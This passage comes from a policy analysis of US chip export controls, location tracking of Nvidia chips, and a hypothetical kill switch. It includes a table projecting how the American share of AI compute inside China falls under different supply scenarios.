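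Nvidia's popularity gives American companies income and some power to set technical standards, but it gives the US government leverage only if the government can threaten to take something away. A customer who fears that threat has a reason to buy less. BIS is committed to both "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and tightening control over who may use it remotely. Most customers can probably accept some controls if Washington applies them predictably. They have more to fear if it uses their dependence as leverage in unrelated disputes.

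Nvidia and the trade associations add that requiring trackers will drive customers away. The evidence for this is mixed. China's regulators did cite American tracking proposals when they summoned Nvidia, so the proposals caused diplomatic trouble. But Gulf companies accepted reporting requirements, and foreign neoclouds that want new chips have little choice but to accept Fleet Intelligence. For now, a buyer who dislikes being tracked will usually put up with it. The objection will become stronger if another maker can offer comparable chips in large numbers without a tracker. Nvidia could then lose orders over a requirement that looked harmless in 2026.

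Mollman reports that Nvidia told the US government in its export licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, and that Warren questioned whether this understated the risk. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this claim. But if it was right, a switch in its chips would mostly affect internet companies and AI laboratories, and would miss the military systems that an attacker would most want to disable.

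### How fast the dependence is shrinking

Suspicion of a kill switch is only one reason China's dependence on American chips is falling. American export bans have also reduced that dependence, and Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before the CAC summoned Nvidia. The clearest effect of China's own restrictions is the stockpile in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so admitting all 600,000 H200s would raise the American share of China's computing power from about 50% to 63%, based on ChinaTalk's figures.

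A simple calculation gives an idea of the speed. It assumes that China starts with 0.9 million H100 equivalents of American chips and the same amount of Chinese chips, that it adds 0.6 million H100 equivalents of Chinese chips each year, and that no chips wear out. The yearly figure is about the middle of the range implied by Huawei's output in early 2026, and it leaves out other Chinese makers.

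| American share of compute inside China | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more American chips arrive | 50% | 38% | 30% | 25% |
| Smuggling and licensed sales add 0.3 million a year | 50% | 44% | 42% | 40% |
| Beijing admits the Hong Kong stockpile in the first year, then nothing | 50% | 50% | 42% | 36% |

Even if American supplies stopped completely, the American share would take two years to fall to 30%. If smuggling continues at a few hundred thousand chips a year, the share hardly falls after the first year. Faster Chinese production would speed up the decline, while the 3 million RTX cards would slow it. If each card did only a tenth of the work of an H100, together they would add more compute than all the H20s in China.

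The value of a switch probably falls faster than these percentages, because Beijing is moving the most sensitive users off foreign chips first. The rule for state-funded data centres and the notices about government work reduce the number of targets that would matter most in a war. The remaining targets are mainly commercial services and the training of advanced models. Shutting these down would still be expensive, and China could depend on foreign chips for training for several more years, because its own chips are furthest behind there.
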